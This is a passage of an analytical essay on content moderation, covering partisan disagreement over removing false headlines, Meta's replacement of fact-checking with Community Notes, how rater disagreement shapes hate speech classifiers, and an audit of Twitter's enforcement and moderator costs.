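All three methods rely on what respondents said about accuracy, and some respondents may have just repeated the notice. But the methods have different weaknesses and produced the same result, and beliefs about the headlines seem unlikely to account for most of a gap this large.

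### Other facts that could divide the parties

The notice settled only whether the headline was false. Respondents could still disagree about how much harm a false headline does, or about whether platforms treat the two parties alike. Appel and colleagues suggest that Republicans may want less removal because they think moderators single them out. That would be a factual disagreement about the moderators, even if everyone agreed that the headline was false.

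In a second survey, reported in *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* (Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues, 2023), 2,564 Americans each judged 16 invented cases in late 2021. The cases involved denial of the 2020 election result, the Holocaust or climate change, or false claims about vaccines. Each case described who had posted the misinformation, whether that person had done it before, and what had happened as a result, from nothing to several deaths. Severe consequences raised the probability that respondents would remove the posts by 9 percentage points compared with no consequences. Republicans were less willing than Democrats to remove posts at every level of harm. Because respondents were told the consequences, different guesses about them cannot fully explain this gap.

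The parties also held very different beliefs about the topics. For example, 84 percent of Democrats but only 32 percent of Republicans rejected the claim that the election had been stolen from Donald Trump. When Kozyreva and colleagues compared only people with accurate beliefs about a topic, Republicans were still less likely than Democrats to act. But the researchers did not assign beliefs at random, so Republicans who rejected the stolen-election claim may have been unusual in other ways.

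Holocaust denial avoids most of this problem because only about 5 percent of respondents, whatever their party, rejected the historical fact. It was the only topic on which most Republicans chose removal, which suggests that agreeing on the facts helps people agree on removal. But Appel and colleagues point out that the parties still differed by about 30 points in their support for removal.

Better evidence about harm could still change some minds. AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) describes a field experiment that cut more than 15,000 Facebook and Instagram users' exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70 percent for three months. The reduction had no measurable effect on their belief in false claims or on political polarization. This gives some reason to reconsider to people who support removal only because they think it keeps others from being misled, although the experiment could not show what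 would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed for years. It does not affect the case for removal made by people who think a platform should not spread lies regardless of their effect.

### Agreement on what to remove first

Partisans agree more about hate speech than these results might suggest. In December 2023, Solomon, Hall and colleagues showed 3,357 Americans descriptions of hostile posts and asked whether they would remove the posts or deactivate the account (*Illusory interparty disagreement*, 2024). The researchers varied the group attacked, the severity of the language, and the poster's party and position.

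Democrats and Republicans were both more willing to act against posts attacking Black people or Jews than posts attacking white people, and both acted more often as the language got worse. Neither party was more lenient toward its own side. The main exception to this agreement was that Democrats prioritized posts attacking Palestinians over posts attacking white people, while Republicans did not. But Democrats expected Republicans to remove more anti-white posts and fewer anti-Black posts than they actually would, and Republicans underestimated how often Democrats would remove anti-white and antisemitic posts.

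The parties did differ in how much they wanted removed. Democrats were usually 10 to 20 points more likely to remove a post, and the difference reached 24.9 points for dehumanizing language. In the headline experiment, too, the parties differed over whether to remove content rather than whose content to remove. Even if both parties accepted a platform's ranking of posts by severity, the platform would still have to choose a cutoff, as the hospital did.

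People also differ by race and gender in whether they want comments removed. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, found that these differences do not simply reflect how toxic each group finds the comments, which matters when platforms train classifiers on people's labels.

### Preferences borrowed from party leaders

Appel and colleagues could not tell whether the preference gap came from deeply held values or from people adopting their party leaders' positions. Some evidence supports the second explanation. About fifteen years before their paper, the psychologists Nicole Lindner and Brian Nosek found that Democrats were more protective of free speech than Republicans. If the parties can reverse positions that quickly, those positions probably don't follow from fixed differences in character.

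A preference adopted from party leaders can still be a value, since people take many of their values from parents, teachers or churches. The full-knowledge test applies to a preference wherever it came from. If a Republican first opposed removal because party leaders did, but would still oppose it after learning everything about the headlines, their effects and the moderators, then that person has a value disagreement with Democrats. But some people follow their leaders because they trust them to know whether platforms moderate fairly. Their preference depends on a factual belief they took from those leaders, and full knowledge might change it. The surveys cannot distinguish between these two kinds of people.

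Someone might also appeal to free speech only when it is convenient. Solomon and colleagues cite research finding that people with more racial prejudice were more likely to endorse free speech as a value, but only when the speech concerned race. But they judge Republicans' reluctance to remove posts relatively principled, because it extended to posts attacking white people. That seems right for the group, though an average can't rule out prejudice in individuals.

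Where a preference comes from matters to a platform mainly because it affects how long the preference will last. A moderation rule based on the parties' current positions may lose support when their leaders change their minds.

### Meta's two arguments for ending fact-checking

On January 7, 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would end its third-party fact-checking program in the United States. It replaced the program with Community Notes, in which users add context to posts and rate one another's notes. It also relaxed its moderation more generally. Meta argued that its systems made too many mistakes and that people should be free to say more.

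The argument about mistakes is a claim of measurement failure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been of content that had not broken the rules. People who disagree about the rules can agree that this is bad. But the fact-checkers did not remove posts. A rating of "false" led to a label and could make a post less visible, according to *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, an opinion from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation. The error rate was therefore a reason to repair the removal systems, and it had little bearing on whether to keep the fact-checkers.

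Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a separate measurement claim that the fact-checkers were politically biased. Evidence could have tested this, but Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, notes that he offered none.

The argument from free expression, that a platform should not hold back a post for being false, applies even if fact-checkers are always right. Appel and colleagues found a similar preference more often among Republicans, but they asked about removal, and the parties may be closer on milder measures such as labels. Meta accepts the argument only in part. Its *Community Notes PAO* (2026) confirms that it still removes misinformation likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes.

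The digital-rights group EFF (2025) treated the two arguments separately. It welcomed Meta's admission that automated moderation made many mistakes, but objected when it learned that the company had also rewritten its hateful conduct rules. Both arguments may also have been pretexts. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) describes the decision as a concession to the Trump administration.

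### What has changed since

Meta says it halved its moderation mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, partly by switching off unreliable automated systems and requiring more confidence before a removal. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75 percent. Worldwide, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives a precision, the share of removals that were correct, of more than 90 percent on Facebook and 87 percent on Instagram. By mid-2026 the figures were about 91 and 92 percent, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). These figures are better than the earlier estimate of one or two mistakes in ten, but that estimate left out large spam attacks and may not be comparable. Meta also measures precision itself, using human labelers who it acknowledges sometimes make mistakes.

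Some of the improvement comes from removing fewer posts. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook acted on 3.4 million posts for hateful content in early 2025, the fewest since 2018. The digital-rights group SMEX argues that fewer mistakes are largely a by-product of less enforcement. If a platform goes from 1,000 removals with 150 mistakes to 500 removals with 75, it has halved its mistakes, but 15% of its removals are still wrong. Raising the confidence needed for removal can improve precision, but it leaves up more posts that break the rules, and choosing between wrongful removals and missed violations is a value judgment.

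Meta tracks the posts it misses through prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. For violent and graphic content on Facebook, this rose from 0.06–0.07 percent in late 2024 to about 0.09 percent in early 2025 and 0.20–0.21 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The policy change may not be the main cause. Meta attributes the latest rise to real-world events, and between these measurements it changed how it trained the reviewers who label the samples. Prevalence also depends on the rules, so it can fall when a company permits something it used to ban, even if users see the same posts.

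Community Notes is harder to judge. Meta publishes a note only if enough users who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful, and the note does not make the post less visible. This could suit people who dislike both falsehoods and removal. But the rule can block notes on the most divisive claims, because raters split on them. Notes may also appear too late. The Oversight Board cites a study of X's similar program, whose algorithm Meta adopted, in which only 8.3 percent of proposed notes were published, after an average delay of 26 hours.

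Meta told Mantzarlis that it now labels twice as many American posts a day as it did with fact-checkers. Mantzarlis also checked Instagram posts that the news agency AFP's US bureau had debunked since April 2025, and found that only 3.0 percent had a note, compared with 20.5 percent on X. Meta's claim and the low Instagram rate can both be right, because users choose different posts to check than professionals do. In the month before the November 2026 midterm elections, Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, collected 6,519 published notes. About a quarter concerned American politics, and many of the notes offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact. Some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had not let its fact-checkers flag.

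Whether 3 percent is a failure depends on what the notes are for. If they are meant to replace fact-checking, they miss nearly all the posts that AFP thought worth correcting. But Meta told the Oversight Board that notes are meant more broadly to add context to any post, including opinions. AFP's list is the wrong measure for that purpose, and a count of notes is not much better, because it doesn't measure whether they help readers. The Board has asked Meta to keep professional fact-checking alongside notes as it tests them in 16 Latin American countries, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, objects that the company's headline numbers, 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, do not show that the program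 works. Outsiders cannot easily check whether it does, because as of early November 2026 Meta published only the previous day's successful notes, without the rejected ones or the ratings.

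## How raters disagree about hate speech

Nobody can check whether a post is hateful the way a fact-checker can check a headline, so companies that build hate speech classifiers rely on raters, people who label examples. Several raters usually label each post, and the company keeps the label that most of them chose. It trains the classifier to predict that label, then measures how often the classifier matches the majority on posts that were not in the training data.

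When a company labels posts by majority vote, it treats a rater in the minority as wrong. If two raters call a post hateful and one does not, the post is labeled hateful in the training data, and a classifier that agrees with the third rater is scored as wrong. That is the right result if the third rater misread the post. But that rater may have understood it as well as the others did and have a higher threshold for calling something hateful. In that case the company has settled a value disagreement by majority vote, probably without noticing the disagreement.

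The effect of adding raters depends on why they disagree. Suppose each rater has a 30 percent chance of calling a certain kind of post hateful. By majority vote, a panel of three will label the post hateful 21.6 percent of the time, a panel of five 16.3 percent, and a very large panel almost never. Adding raters therefore removes errors if the 30 percent are slips and everyone would call the post harmless on reflection. But if 30 percent of the public sincerely find the post hateful, a larger panel removes their opinion from the labels while making the labels look more reliable.

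A company's written policy can set the standard for raters to apply only if it is precise. A policy that bans "hateful" posts without saying how hostile a post must be leaves the cutoff to each rater. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which giving raters a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement. Experienced raters disagree too. In another study the paper cites, the moderators of a popular Reddit forum disagreed with one another on 29 percent of removed posts.

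More elaborate ways of combining labels often assume, as a majority vote does, that every item has one true label. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 120 works on the subject, describes a family of models, dating from 1979, that estimate how often each rater errs and give more weight to the reliable ones. Because these models still assume one true label, a rater who consistently dissents looks unreliable.

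### Five influences on a label

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a statistical model that allows for both error and sincere disagreement. If rater i labels item j in round t, the label is

Y_ijt ~ f(μ_j + δ_ij, β_j, ρ_i, σ_ijt)

where "~" means that the label partly depends on chance, and f is whatever process turns the five terms into a choice of label. The terms are:

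- μ_j, the shared reading of the item, which is how raters in general understand it;
- δ_ij, this rater's stable departure from the shared reading of this item;
- β_j, the item's ambiguity, which makes it hard for everyone;
- ρ_i, the rater's general tendency across items, such as strictness or a habit of missing sarcasm;
- σ_ijt, momentary noise from tiredness, distraction and the like.

The sum μ_j + δ_ij is the label the rater believes to be right. The other three terms affect how consistently the rater expresses that belief. Standard practice in machine learning leaves out δ_ij, which assumes that all raters believe the same label μ_j is right and that any difference between their labels is error.

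An invented example shows how to tell value disagreement from measurement failure. Ana and Ben label four posts as hateful (H) or not (N), then label them again a month later without seeing their earlier answers. Finally, they reread each post and say whether they stand by their labels.

| Post | Ana, rounds 1 and 2 | Ben, rounds 1 and 2 | On rereading | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A joke that women can't drive | H, H | N, N | Both stand by their labels | Different readings (δ) |
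| "Typical," under a report of an immigrant's arrest | H, N | N, H | Neither is sure | Ambiguity (β) |
| Sarcastic praise of an ethnic group | H, H | N, N | Ben missed the sarcasm, as he often does | General tendency (ρ) |
| A call to burn down a mosque | H, H | N, H | Ben was tired the first time | Momentary noise (σ) |

In the first round, Ana chose "hateful" and Ben chose "not hateful" for every post, so a company that collected only one round would see four identical disagreements. In the second round, both repeated their labels for the joke and the sarcastic praise. Only the rereading shows that they disagree about the joke and that Ben made a mistake about the praise. With so few labels, chance could produce any of these patterns, so a real study needs many posts and raters.

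The terms do not correspond exactly to values and measurement. Ana might read a post differently from Ben because she knows that a phrase in it is a coded insult, which would put a factual disagreement into δ. A value disagreement can also end up in ρ. Someone who thinks platforms should tolerate very little hostility will be strict about every post, and the model treats that strictness as a distortion of their labels, although it may reflect what they believe.

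### Raters judging one another's labels

Chew and colleagues also propose a test for whether a set of labels reflects one shared standard or several. Raters judge whether one another's labels make sense, and a statistical model then estimates what affects their verdicts:

log-odds(judge k accepts rater i's label for item j) = α + rater_i + judge_k + item_j + pair_ik

Here α sets the overall rate of acceptance. If the verdicts vary mostly by item, some items are hard but people apply roughly the same standard. If they vary mostly by person, or if certain pairs of people keep accepting each other's labels, the raters probably hold different standards.

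The data came from a task unrelated to hate speech, in which four raters read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. They also explained each label. Two months later, the same raters judged whether each label and its explanation made sense, without knowing who had written it. A typical label had about a 90 percent chance of acceptance.

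| Source of variation in the verdicts | Estimated variance |
|---|---|
| Who judged the label | 1.16 |
| The item | 0.94 |
| The particular pair of rater and judge | 0.23 |
| Who gave the label | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual standards describe these data better than a single truth does, but the table only partly supports this. They say that under individual standards, variation by rater and by pair should far exceed variation by item. Here, the item matters about four times as much as the pair. The judges differed most of all, but that shows only that some people accepted more labels than others. In four of the pairs, people also judged their own labels, which they may have favored.

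They offer a second line of evidence by comparing two definitions of error. When an error meant departing from the consensus label, error rates varied more between items than between raters. When it meant a rater later rejecting their own label, error rates varied greatly between raters and hardly at all between items. On ambiguous items, the odds of departing from the consensus were about nine times higher, but the odds of rejecting one's own label were about a third lower. So raters who gave unusual answers to ambiguous items apparently tended to stand by them. However, both figures partly reflect how ambiguity was defined. An item counted as ambiguous if the raters accepted more than one label for it, so a rater who rejects their own unusual label makes the item less likely to count as ambiguous.

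Momentary noise is the least certain part of the results. The raters never labeled the sentences a second time, so Chew and colleagues scored each label in two ways and treated the scores as two rounds. They also warn that two people who keep agreeing may share a bad habit, such as relying on how many words the sentences have in common. The study shows that researchers can estimate most of the terms from real labels, but the size of each term for hate speech remains unknown.

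### Scoring a classifier against each rater

Gordon and colleagues showed in 2021 how much a classifier's apparent success can depend on the majority vote. They used 1.8 million online comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit, each of which four to ten people had rated as toxic or not. Some people had rated the same comment more than once, and the researchers used these repeat labels, about 100,000 in all, to apply the repetition test to raters.

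They wanted to compare the classifier with each rater's "primary" label, the one that person would choose most often if asked again and again. Let p be the chance that a given label differs from the primary one. Two labels from the same person then disagree with probability

r = 2p(1 − p), which gives p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

In one group of disputed comments, raters contradicted themselves 29.1 percent of the time, which implies that the chance p of a rater giving a label other than their usual one was about 0.18. The researchers used p to correct the share of raters on each side. With two possible labels, if a share s of raters called a comment toxic, an estimated (s − p)/(1 − 2p) would usually do so. For a comment that 60 percent of raters called toxic, the corrected share is about 65 percent, so about a third of raters still disagree with the majority.

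They reported the results as AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1.

The best published classifier had an AUC of 0.95 against majority labels. A hypothetical classifier that always predicted the majority label reached only 0.73 against individual raters' labels, with inconsistent labels removed. A real classifier that the researchers tested scored 0.97 against majority labels and 0.73 against these individual labels. The drop came from counting every rater's opinion rather than from removing inconsistent labels, since the hypothetical classifier scored slightly lower, at 0.70, when those labels were left in.

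The imaginary classifier also caught only 49 percent of the individual "toxic" labels that remained after the correction, because the rest were on comments that most raters considered harmless. A company that trains on majority labels would leave those comments up even if its classifier worked perfectly. Disagreement mattered much less for tasks with a clearer answer. When Gordon and colleagues applied the same method to identifying which meaning a word has in a sentence, a perfect predictor of the majority matched 99.7 percent of individual labels.

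The figure of 0.73 depends on how the noise is estimated, and another way of estimating it gave 0.81. In a check on comments that the same person had labeled at least three times, the correction moved the AUC only about 36 percent of the way to the value based on people's usual labels. The method would also count a stable mistake, such as Ben's habit of missing sarcasm, as an opinion. The gap between 0.95 and 0.73 therefore cannot be used to estimate how much people's values differ.

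### The line between hateful and offensive

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied HateXplain, a public collection of 20,148 posts. Three paid raters had labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The raters did not all agree on 48.7 percent of the posts set aside for training classifiers.

In the test set, the raters split on 950 posts. On 405 of those, or 42.6 percent, they all chose either "hate speech" or "offensive," so they agreed that the post was abusive but disagreed about how bad it was. Muhumuza and colleagues see this as a sign that people differ on where offensive speech becomes hateful. At least one rater called each of the other 545 posts normal, so most of the splits were about whether the post was abusive at all.

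Raters disagreed most often about posts labeled offensive: they split on 67.9 percent of these, compared with 50.5 percent of hate speech posts and 35.5 percent of normal posts. Carelessness could also explain part of this pattern, because "offensive" lies between the other two labels and a small error in either direction can change a rater's choice.

The best evidence against carelessness as the cause of disagreement comes from the words raters highlighted to justify their labels. Muhumuza and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of words both raters highlighted by the number at least one of them highlighted. If two people highlight four words each and three are the same, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. Among pairs who disagreed over "hate speech" and "offensive," 58.2 percent had an overlap of at least 0.5, and some highlighted exactly the same words. The average overlap was 0.59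 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one. If skimming had caused the disagreements, pairs who disagreed should have had less overlap than pairs who agreed.

Inattention is therefore unlikely to explain most of these splits, but a rater may still have taken a sarcastic phrase literally or misunderstood how the instructions distinguished the two labels. And if a short post contains one slur, nearly all raters will highlight it, however they interpret the rest.

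The researchers then tried to train classifiers that could handle the disputed posts. They trained one on majority labels and another on the share of raters who chose each label. A third learned a separate output for each of 106 raters and averaged those outputs.

| What the classifier learned from | Accuracy where raters agreed | Accuracy where raters split | Average confidence in its mistakes on hateful-or-offensive posts |
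|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Shares of raters | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| Separate raters, averaged | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

None of the methods improved accuracy on the disputed posts. A classifier trained on shares can learn that raters split two to one, but it must still output one label. Averaging the separate outputs amounts to repeating the vote inside the classifier, as Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge. Measuring accuracy also requires a single right answer, and when raters split two to one the obvious candidate is the majority's label, which one of the three raters rejected. The averaged classifier did become less confident when it was wrong, which could help a platform decide which posts to send to a person.

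Three raters per post are too few to show why they disagree. A lone dissenter may hold a considered view or may have made a mistake. Gordon and colleagues estimated that a label in the Jigsaw data had on average a 12.2 percent chance of differing from the rater's usual one. If all raters held the same view and made mistakes at that rate, three of them would still disagree on 3 × 0.122 × 0.878, or about 32 percent, of posts with two possible labels. That rate may be too low for some tasks, since Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that raters answered inconsistently about 25 percent of the time across four language tasks. HateXplain has no repeat labels and no information about who the raters were, so nobody can calculate how many of its disagreements come from mistakes.

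### Apparent disagreements

Raters can also give different answers without disagreeing. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) reports many such cases among Reddit comments in six languages. Three raters read each comment with the surrounding conversation. Those who thought it might be toxic answered questions about what it implied, such as whom it was about and whether it accused that person or group of bad behavior. The raters later reviewed 47 of the English comments, corrected their mistakes and sorted the remaining disagreements by cause.

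All three raters initially gave the same answer for 34 to 82 percent of the comments, depending on the question. With mistakes corrected and compatible answers counted as agreement, the figure was at least 72 percent for every question. For example, one comment discussed whether God was punishing Turkey with an earthquake and criticized President Erdoğan for abandoning secularism. One rater recorded that Muslim Turks had come to harm, and another recorded bad behavior by Erdoğan. Both answers fit because they described different parts of the comment.

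Such differences come from a form that allows only one answer when several apply. The model of Chew and colleagues has no separate term for this, though Xu and Jurgens list task design, the data and the raters as distinct sources of disagreement. A company that mistook these differences for a conflict of values would try to resolve a dispute that didn't exist.

Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, meaning that the raters read a comment differently but accepted one another's readings as reasonable. They may have been generous, since they were sorting their own disagreements. They had also already agreed that each of the 47 comments had a toxic implication, so the study provides more evidence about how raters interpret toxic comments than about how they decide which comments are toxic. On whether a comment was toxic, agreement ranged from 0.32 to 0.60 across the six languages,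 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Whose labels count

One proposal for settling disputed labels is to ask the people a slur targets. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tried this in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* with reclaimed slurs, which some members of the targeted group now use with pride or affection. Black, LGBTQ and female raters each labeled 100 posts containing a slur against their own group, with six to nine raters per slur. For each post, they said whether they would want a moderation system to report it if its author belonged to the group, and then if the author did not.

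Raters often changed their answers depending on the author's assumed identity, but members of the same group still agreed little. Their agreement on whether to report a post, measured on a similar scale, ranged from 0.17 to 0.20 when they assumed the author belonged to their group, and from −0.06 to 0.25 when they assumed the author did not.

This is a partial version of the fixed-facts test, because everyone made the same assumption about the author. But the raters saw only the text of each post and had to guess the rest of the context. Two people disagreed about a tweet that mentioned "a lemonade moment" because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. More context could settle that kind of disagreement. Interviews with seven of the raters suggested that family and personal history also affected their judgments, and more context might not change those.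 The groups were very small and came from networks of AI researchers, so we can't tell from the study how common either kind of disagreement is.

Chance and colleagues also compared the raters with Perspective API, an automated tool that scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1. For posts containing the slur against Black people, the average gap between the tool's score and the share of raters who would report the post was 0.42 when the author was presented as Black and 0.14 when not. The tool gives a post the same score whoever wrote it, so it cannot match both sets of judgments. Some of its errors had nothing to do with values. For example, it gave a high score to a post about smoking because a British word for cigarettes is also a slur against gay men.

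Groups can differ on average even when their members disagree among themselves, and then the choice of raters affects who benefits from moderation. Chen and Lee simulated this with judgments from 16,221 Americans on about 102,000 comments. They drew hypothetical teams of 20 moderators, removed the comments those teams would have removed, and measured how much this reduced the toxicity each group perceived. As the share of men on the teams rose from 10 to 90 percent, the reduction for women fell from 22.5 to 12 percent.

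Teams of moderators that matched the American population still protected Black users and lesbian, gay and bisexual users least. Even when a majority of five moderators decided, Black users remained less protected than white users until about 60 percent of the moderators were Black. To test the voting rules, Chen and Lee had to estimate how people would have judged comments those people had not seen, and no platform works exactly like the simulation. But the simulation still shows that hiring raters is partly a decision about whose standards to apply, even if the company treats it as a matter of cost.

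Using language models as raters does not avoid that decision. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) compared four small models with human raters from many countries. In most comparisons, the models least resembled young men from sub-Saharan Africa, even though these men were the largest group of raters. The finding rests on a single dataset with enough information about its raters. The results were also almost identical across models, perhaps because the models were trained on similar text, as the researchers suggest, or perhaps because of the study's method.

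### Judging requests to AI models

People also disagree about what AI models should refuse to do. Companies often screen requests to chatbots with classifiers that label them harmful or harmless, which raises the same questions about whose judgment the classifier learns. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests from 0 to 100. They chose mostly borderline requests, such as one asking which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm.

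Features of a request's content, such as a risk to children or a connection with crime, accounted for about 27 percent of the variation in ratings. Raters' demographic and psychological traits accounted for about 2 percent, or 7 percent when the researchers allowed for combinations of traits. People who had experienced more toxicity online tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower ones. But these traits are poor predictors of any one person's ratings, so a company could balance its panel by gender, politics and education and still not know which views it had left out.

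A person's own ratings were more useful than group averages for predicting that person's other ratings. Li and colleagues gave language models 100 of each person's ratings and had them predict the other 50. With these examples, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was off by an average of 19.6 points. With the average ratings of all 100 people as examples, it was off by 25.4 points, only slightly better than 26.3 with no examples.

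Some of the disagreement must therefore be stable, since a model could not predict pure noise. That stable part may reflect different values or just different uses of the scale, since someone who gives every request a high number is also easy to predict. Each person rated each request only once, so Li and colleagues could not measure how often people would have contradicted themselves. The raters saw only the requests, not the models' answers, so they were judging what might go wrong rather than harm a model had done.

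## Hate speech that Twitter's rules banned and left online

Raters often disagree about which posts are hateful, but a platform can also leave up posts that clearly break its rules. In September 2022, Twitter's hateful conduct policy banned attacks on people for their race, religion, gender and similar traits. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) found that about 80 percent of the tweets posted on one day that broke this rule were still online five months later. They attribute this mainly to how the company spent its money rather than to the difficulty of recognizing hate speech, which would make it an enforcement failure.

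### One day of tweets

The researchers used a dataset of all 375 million public tweets from a 24-hour period in September 2022, each captured about ten minutes after it appeared. They drew samples totaling 540,000 tweets from eight languages and from four countries where people mostly tweet in English. Two-thirds of each sample was random, and the rest favored tweets that had already attracted likes, replies and shares.

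Three native speakers labeled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's policy. Insults that did not target a protected group counted as offensive, and the policy allowed them. The majority label usually stood, but the study's first author reviewed every tweet that any of the three had labeled hateful and could correct the label. For part of the sample, the raters also marked scams and adult content.

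In February 2023 the researchers checked whether each tweet was still available. They counted a tweet as removed if Twitter had suspended the account or if someone had deleted the tweet. They could not tell whether Twitter or the user had deleted it, so their count probably overstates how many tweets Twitter removed.

### What Twitter removed

These were the results for the random samples in the eight languages:

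| Type of tweet | Number found | Removed after five months |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful, not violent | 646 | 20.4% |
| Hateful and violent | 60 | 20.0% |
| Adult content | 1,269 | 50.0% |
| Scam | 147 | 56.5% |

Suspensions accounted for less than half of the hateful tweets that disappeared. Twitter suspended 8.4 percent of the users who had posted a hateful tweet and 8.2 percent of the others.

Tonneau and colleagues then compared tweets that were alike in language, retweets and other respects. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. For hate speech the difference was 0.2 points, or 2.6 points in a larger sample with fewer adjustments. But Twitter did act on some hate speech. Another check compared users with similar accounts and similar other tweets. The odds of suspension were about 1.7 times as high for users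 with a hateful tweet as for users with a neutral one, and about 4.6 times as high for scams and adult content.

More severe hate speech was not removed more often, although the sample had only 60 violent tweets, too few for the researchers to detect a difference smaller than about 15 percentage points. Removal did not rise with reach either, and in the eight languages, hateful tweets with more early engagement were slightly less likely to disappear.

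Twitter's own totals also suggest that it removed little of the hateful content. In the European Commission's *Information provided by the IT companies about measures taken* (2022), Twitter reports removing 1,293,178 pieces of hateful content in the second half of 2021, or about 7,000 a day. That is about 3 percent of the 225,000 hateful tweets that Tonneau and colleagues estimate users posted each day in the eight languages alone. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and Twitter's total leaves out tweets that disappeared when it suspended an account.

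### Classifiers that could sort tweets but not judge them

Two measures describe how well a classifier finds hate speech:

precision = hateful tweets flagged / all tweets flagged

recall = hateful tweets flagged / all hateful tweets

A classifier with low precision flags many harmless tweets, and one with low recall misses many hateful ones. It is hard to achieve both high precision and high recall when hate speech is rare. Suppose that 290 of 100,000 tweets are hateful, about the average rate in the audit. A classifier that flags 90 percent of the hateful tweets and 2 percent of the others will flag 261 hateful tweets and 1,994 harmless ones, so its precision is only 12 percent. A stricter cutoff might flag 58 hateful tweets and 50 harmless ones, which raises precision to 54 percent but lowers recall from 90 percent to 20 percent.

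Tonneau and colleagues found this trade-off in every language. Many of the false alarms were rude tweets that attacked no protected group, or tweets that quoted hate speech to criticize or report it. GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, caught most of the hate speech but also flagged far too many other tweets. The test may have been unfair to GPT-5.1, because it was told to count "subtle or implicit negativity" toward a group as hate, a broader rule than the one the raters applied. Newer models may also do better.

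A classifier too inaccurate to remove tweets by itself can still help people find hateful ones. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2 percent of tweets with the highest scores. In the example above, the top 3,200 tweets would include 145 hateful ones. Deleting all 3,200 would mostly remove tweets that aren't hateful, but a moderator reading them would find about one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 when reading at random.

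*HateDay* (2024), an earlier paper on the same data by several of the same researchers, estimates that having people review 1 percent of a day's tweets would catch 20 to 40 percent of the hate speech in most languages and countries. To catch more than 80 percent, they would have to review at least 10 percent of all tweets.

### The price of enough moderators

Tonneau and colleagues reduced the workload by aiming to cut people's exposure to hate speech instead of finding every hateful tweet. They simulated a system that ranked tweets by

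hate score × log(1 + early engagement)

and sent them to moderators in that order. The number of tweets that moderators could review in a day was

N = M × r × h / k

where M is the number of moderators, r the tweets each one reads per hour, h the hours worked, and k the number of people who read each tweet. The researchers assumed 100 tweets an hour, eight hours a day and three readers per tweet, so each moderator added about 267 finished reviews a day.

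With the staff numbers in a company report of late 2023, Twitter's moderators would have prevented an estimated 24.5 percent of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over six languages, and almost none in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese. This estimate assumes that 31 percent of moderators' work concerned hate speech. Twitter had cut its workforce since September 2022, so the team in place when the tweets were posted could probably have prevented more.

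Preventing 80 percent would have cost the following:

| Tweets covered | Annual cost | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.3% of revenue | 10% of revenue (United Kingdom) |
| German | $21 million | €50 million, or about $52.5 million (Germany, 2022) |
| All eight languages | 7.9% of revenue | No single regulator covers them all |

The costs are this low because a few tweets attract most of the attention. Two-thirds of the hateful tweets had no engagement in their first ten minutes, while the most popular 11 percent received 80 percent of the engagement. Finding 80 percent of all hateful tweets, popular or not, would cost 16.6 percent of revenue. If one person read each tweet instead of three, the 7.9 percent in the table would fall to 2.6 percent.

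The simulation is optimistic in other ways. It assumes that moderators recognize every hateful tweet they read. It also uses engagement from the first ten minutes both to rank the tweets and to measure how much engagement moderators would prevent. Moderators cannot prevent engagement that has already happened, so the estimate relies on early engagement predicting later engagement. The costs cover wages but not managers, training or software. A company deciding what to spend would also consider the fine it expected to pay, which may be far below the maximum.

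### From the results to a cause

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate speech persisted because of how Twitter allocated its resources. Their argument has five premises:

1. Twitter's written rule banned these tweets.
2. Twitter left most of them up, and whether a tweet was hateful made little difference to its removal.
3. Twitter removed scams and adult content much more often, so it was able to enforce some rules.
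4. Classifiers could rank tweets well enough for moderators to find much of the hate speech that people saw.
5. Twitter could have afforded the moderators.

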